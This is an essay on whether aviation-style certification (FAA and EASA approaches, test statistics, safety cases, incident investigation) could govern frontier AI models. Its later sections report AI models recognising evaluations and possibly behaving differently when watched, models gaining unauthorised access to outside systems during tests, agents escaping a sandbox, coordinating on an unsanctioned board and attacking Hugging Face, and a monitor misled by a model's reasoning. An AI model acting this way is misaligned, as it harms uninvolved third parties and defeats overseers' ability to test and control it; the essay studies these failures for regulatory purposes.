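The industry standard is late. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European partner EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026 the document was still a draft, with a target date of December 31 (EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*). The first edition will cover only AI trained on examples with known answers, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that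 the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

They also report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable qualities, such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. This is nearly the reverse of its approach to ordinary software, which relies on evidence about development. Measuring the finished network is again subject to the limits of testing, which may help explain why the highest levels are so difficult.

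The roadmap said that methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years, or between mid-2027 and mid-2029. That period has not ended, but much work on highly critical systems remains if a standard stops at level C.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started earlier than the FAA, publishing its first AI roadmap in 2020. The Air Current wrote in 2024 that the FAA had long since ceded leadership on AI to EASA. While the FAA learns from individual projects and generalises later, EASA writes general guidance first. It asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the network works on inputs it was not trained on. Developers must check that their data is complete and correctly labelled, and test the network on separate data.

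EASA also wants a precise description of the conditions a system is built to handle. For the runway camera, it might specify daylight, a minimum visibility and paved runways. EASA calls this description a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). Even if engineers can't explain an answer, they can show that the system gave it under the declared conditions.

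In June 2026 EASA proposed that a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be catastrophic. The FAA's roadmap has no comparable concession. EASA also published proposed formal rules in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal would adapt the general requirements to each area of aviation.

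Product approvals have kept slipping. Daedalean expected certification by early 2025 for a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft (Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's AI programme manager then said a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. An overview that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of aviation regulators lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no certified product.

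### Should each sector regulate its own AI?

The FAA considers it appropriate to place AI "within the aviation context rather than aviation within an AI context". The roadmap is about aircraft and takes no position on how to govern AI elsewhere, but it has become relevant to that debate.

The roadmap supports the view that existing regulators should govern AI in their own fields. The danger of a network depends on its job. Collins' network needs only level D because it advises on altitude, whereas a network that moved the flight controls could need level A. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents American manufacturers, wants regulators to judge AI by its role in the whole system rather than regulate the model itself. AIA's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* calls for the same safety requirements for systems that do the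 same job, whatever technology they use.

A sector regulator also knows how systems in its industry fail. The FAA could identify which checks don't work for neural networks because it already had a detailed set of checks. A single AI agency would have to learn about runways, drug doses and railway signals all at once. Manufacturers' interest in avoiding a second regulator doesn't make the argument for sector regulators wrong.

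Sector rules can apply even to general-purpose models. EASA's June proposal covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. A company that builds a maintenance assistant on such a model can specify what the assistant is for, test it on that job and take responsibility for the result.

The opposing view is that the FAA's method works only because aviation has an intended function, a set of hazard classes and an accountable designer before AI is introduced. EASA suggests that regulators first ask applicants what task the system will support and what it should not be used for. The developer of a model that writes software, summarises contracts and explains chemistry cannot answer completely. Without a complete answer, engineers have no stated behaviour to test for correctness, and they must assess nearly everything the model can do for innocuity.

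Hazard classes are just as hard to assign, because the same factual error may be harmless in a short story and fatal in a prescription. Some of the worst dangers also fall outside every sector. Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities whether or not any airline or hospital had installed it, and a sector regulator's approval process would not stop a criminal from using a model to break into computers.

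Accountability is also divided. An aircraft maker that trains its own network has the training data and can freeze the weights. A company that builds on someone else's frontier model usually lacks the data, and may not control updates unless it can run its own copy. The model's developer has the data and controls the updates but cannot foresee everything customers will build. Under the FAA's rule for learned AI, a new version of the model would need fresh evidence in every product that used it. Each sector regulator would also need its own AI specialists, as the FAA did when it found that aviation experience was not enough.

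An AI regulator could supply some of what is missing. The permitted uses on the deployment card in *Certified Safe* could stand in for an intended function, and Anthropic's four risks are a rough start on hazard classes. But the card would forbid other uses without preventing them, whereas the runway network, however inaccurate, can only report a position.

So the case for sector regulators is strong when a product has a defined job, but weak for dangers that a frontier model poses before it is put to a particular use. Proposals for an AI regulator are mostly about those dangers. The two approaches can coexist. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements, and EASA is now fitting them into aviation rules, including the ethical requirements that the FAA leaves out.

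## Whether tests of a general-purpose model can support a certificate

A regulator certifying a frontier model before anyone chooses a specific use for it would have to rely heavily on tests, because nobody can trace a requirement through a neural network's weights.

### No fixed job to test against

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the AI companies Databricks and Anyscale, thinks approval before release targets the wrong thing. He argues in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) that a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task a model might receive, every tool it might use and every setting it might work in. Some of those tools don't exist yet. If a company connects a certified model to a new payment system, the regulator can learn little from the earlier tests about what the model will do with it.

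Stoica would regulate AI roughly as the law regulates people, punishing crimes but not locking everyone up because they could commit one. Tests before release would remain as a baseline, but most of the effort would go into continuous, independent assessment of behaviour in use. Systems with more autonomy and wider effects would face heavier duties.

The comparison with people partly supports requiring approval before deployment, though. Stoica's examples include driving and medicine, where people need a licence before they start. Examiners grant these licences without foreseeing every road a driver will use or every patient a doctor will treat.

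A model's abilities also keep changing after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers improve what a finished model can do by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers, or adding software that gives it tools and a memory. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might then need only 10^24, which is below the computation thresholds in both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act.

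The best reply to Stoica is that a gate could cover a few named catastrophes and leave everything else to other rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches how this might work for a model that anyone can use for any purpose. The developer asks experts which abilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, then tests whether the model has them. If the model can't help build a biological weapon even when performing at its best, the regulator doesn't need a list of everything else people might ask of it. To allow for new tools, the developer adds a safety margin for a year of expected improvements. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must make the argument again.

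This works only while models lack the dangerous abilities. Claude Mythos Preview is so good at finding software vulnerabilities that its developer can't argue that it is too weak to help an attacker. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Both claims depend on behaviour across a huge range of situations, so Stoica's objection applies again. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such models.

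### What a clean test record proves

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A model that answers 10,000 test requests without giving a dangerous answer could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, that rate would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers daily.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers: they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Showing that a model fails no more than once in 100 million requests would take 300 million trials without a failure, or three days of traffic at 100 million requests a day. This would be expensive but possible, unlike flying one airplane for 342,000 years.

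Someone would still have to judge 300 million answers. If an automatic checker raised a false alarm on one answer in every thousand, people would have to review 300,000 false alarms. And if the checker couldn't recognise some type of dangerous answer, more trials wouldn't reveal it.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which isn't true of deliberate misuse because attackers search for the requests that work. If 3 in 10,000 phrasings get past a model's safeguards, someone who tries 10,000 phrasings at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. They can then reuse it and share it, so the safeguards could fail almost every time for anyone who has it.

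Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which small changes in the form of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time. They propose a two-stage certificate modelled on aviation. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variation that the system must tolerate. The developer then tests the system from outside, without needing access to its weights.

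The tests use a statistical method called RoMA. To test a camera that detects pedestrians, for example, RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one photograph and records the score the network gives its most likely wrong answer on each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, the curve can be used to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so during the test. This is meant to avoid the 3/n bound for a single photograph. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many photographs and adds a margin of error.

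Levy and Perl demonstrate the procedure on a camera system for automatic emergency braking, with a permitted failure probability of 10^-9 per hour. They divide this allowance among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. It is a worked outline with no measured results, and the numbers look forbidding. Their margin of error comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin t at 99% confidence, the number of photographs needed is

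n = ln(100) / (2t²)

If t is 10^-9, n is about 2.3 × 10^18 photographs. Counting trials without a failure would take about 4.6 billion photographs at the same confidence, so the more sophisticated method needs about 500 million times as many. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative.

In earlier experiments on 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA's robustness estimates came within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. When researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so RoMA's formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still close. In one case, RoMA's estimate of the model's robustness to such errors was 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger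 than aviation's 10^-9 threshold.

RoMA also excludes deliberate attacks, and Levy and Perl leave open how to govern general-purpose models. The method may eventually help with something like a runway camera, but it doesn't yet offer a way to certify a frontier model.

### Models that recognise a test

An aircraft flies the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

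A clean result could then mean either that the model is safe or that it behaves well when it appears to be in a test. More trials of the same sort can't show which is true. Even after ten thousand recognisable tests, the 3/n bound applies only to the model's behaviour in such tests, not to ordinary use.

A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits to see whether recognising a test affected its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the activity linked recognition of a test to a specific choice, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, a regulator can't correct the test results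 for the effect.

One response is to make tests more realistic, and AISI has built a tool that simulates the settings in which companies use models. Evaluators can also accept bad results even when they distrust good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. So a test can give a regulator good grounds to refuse a certificate, but much weaker grounds to grant one.

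Stoica's alternative of watching models in use has a related problem. Companies often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, and AISI finds that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

### Harm before release

Requiring approval before release can't prevent harm during the developer's own testing. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the safeguards used in released versions.

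Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits. One of the incidents happened in January and came to light only in August.

Anthropic believes properly isolated test environments would have prevented all four incidents. It also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake.

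Containment can also conflict with realism. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in AISI's own incident, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the aim was to give the model the same tools a real attacker would have. A sealed environment is safer, but it may be easier to recognise as a test and less informative about real attacks. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It had resumed most of its testing by October.

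So a certification scheme would also need rules for the tests. *Certified Safe* proposes an authorisation step before training, and a regulator could impose those rules then.

### Models change faster than aircraft

A new airliner commonly takes five years or more to develop and certify. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that AI "time horizons" double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

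At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, and would grow about 100,000-fold if the trend lasted five years. This extrapolation isn't a forecast, but it suggests that a model that took as long to certify as an aircraft would be obsolete before it was approved.

A model review wouldn't need to take that long. During a 30-day review, time horizons would grow by only about 20%, and developers could prepare many of the tests during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. Many tests can also be repeated automatically for each new version.

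Agreeing on what counts as a pass is harder to speed up. Collins and the FAA took more than a year to agree for one small network. Even if reports came every six months, as in Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act, time horizons would roughly triple between reports. The other option is to slow development. Anthropic says it supports pacing frontier AI partly because representative tests are hard to design.

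### Incident reporting and investigation

Some aviation practices, such as non-punitive incident reporting, could be useful even if no test can justify a certificate. AI has had a good deal of voluntary reporting, but nothing comparable to the FAA's waiver of penalties.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that included an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic reported the first three of its own incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other developers to review their records. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already drawn on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

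Stoica proposes legal protection for companies that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, sends the most urgent warnings to an official who can suspend the model. That makes sense for an imminent catastrophe, but it would be a poor way to collect reports of minor mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that reporting helps developers learn. Anthropic's pre-release checks now include tests based on its incidents. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, so reporting may have contributed little to it. Nobody has shown that AI incident reporting reduces the number of incidents.

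AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, but two outside groups, METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face.

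The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had compiled the data and then to supply a more complete set of transcripts (METR, 2026). The return visits improved the investigation, but they also show how much it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had still not disclosed everything when it and the investigators published their reports in August.

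Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to investigate its incidents, with the option of an extension. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

Unlike the NTSB, METR could face a conflict of interest. It also evaluates models for both companies, so it may have to investigate a failure that its own evaluators missed.

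### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues trace the practice to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. The developer must explain why its evidence shows that the system is safe, and the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer must show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 10^-7.

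Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case. For the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, it makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's alignment tests provide part of the support for the second claim. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, so a reader can see that this would weaken the second claim. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can hardly count as independent.

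Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, even in older industries, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say that a safety case can give false confidence because a sound one is hard to write and review. That danger may be greater for AI, where the methods are new and few outsiders know enough to challenge a developer's argument.

Researchers have tried aviation's methods for finding hazards on machine learning at least once. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Rismani and colleagues, who found that established hazard analysis methods uncovered risks in machine-learning systems. The methods remained workable only with continuous monitoring after release, so they would support both Stoica's approach and a gate.

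### Rules for the documents that govern a model

Aviation also has strict rules about documentation. Zietsman (2026) accepts in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that traceability breaks down for neural networks. But companies also control models with written instructions, such as a system prompt, which is standing text that sets out how a model should behave in a product. A reviewer can check whether those instructions are complete even if the model is unpredictable.

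Zietsman wants each document to specify what counts as success, what is out of scope, how to check the results, and when the document expires. For example, instructions for a customer-service agent might expire when the company lets the agent issue refunds. Aviation has a similar rule for software tools that help produce certification evidence. If a tool's operating environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent or qualify the tool again.

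In a sample of 34 documents, 32 (94%) scored below 3.5 out of 7 on Zietsman's scale, and none stated when it would expire. The five raters were AI models from two families. An earlier version of the scale, with five criteria, put only 37% of documents below its threshold. Much of the increase comes from adding the expiry criterion, on which every document scored zero. Zietsman acknowledges that designing the scale and then using it to find a gap is circular, and has no data on whether low-scoring documents lead to more failures.

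Anthropic's incidents offer some indirect evidence. None of the four prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the target was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Better instructions may therefore prevent some failures, but a model might not follow even a complete document.
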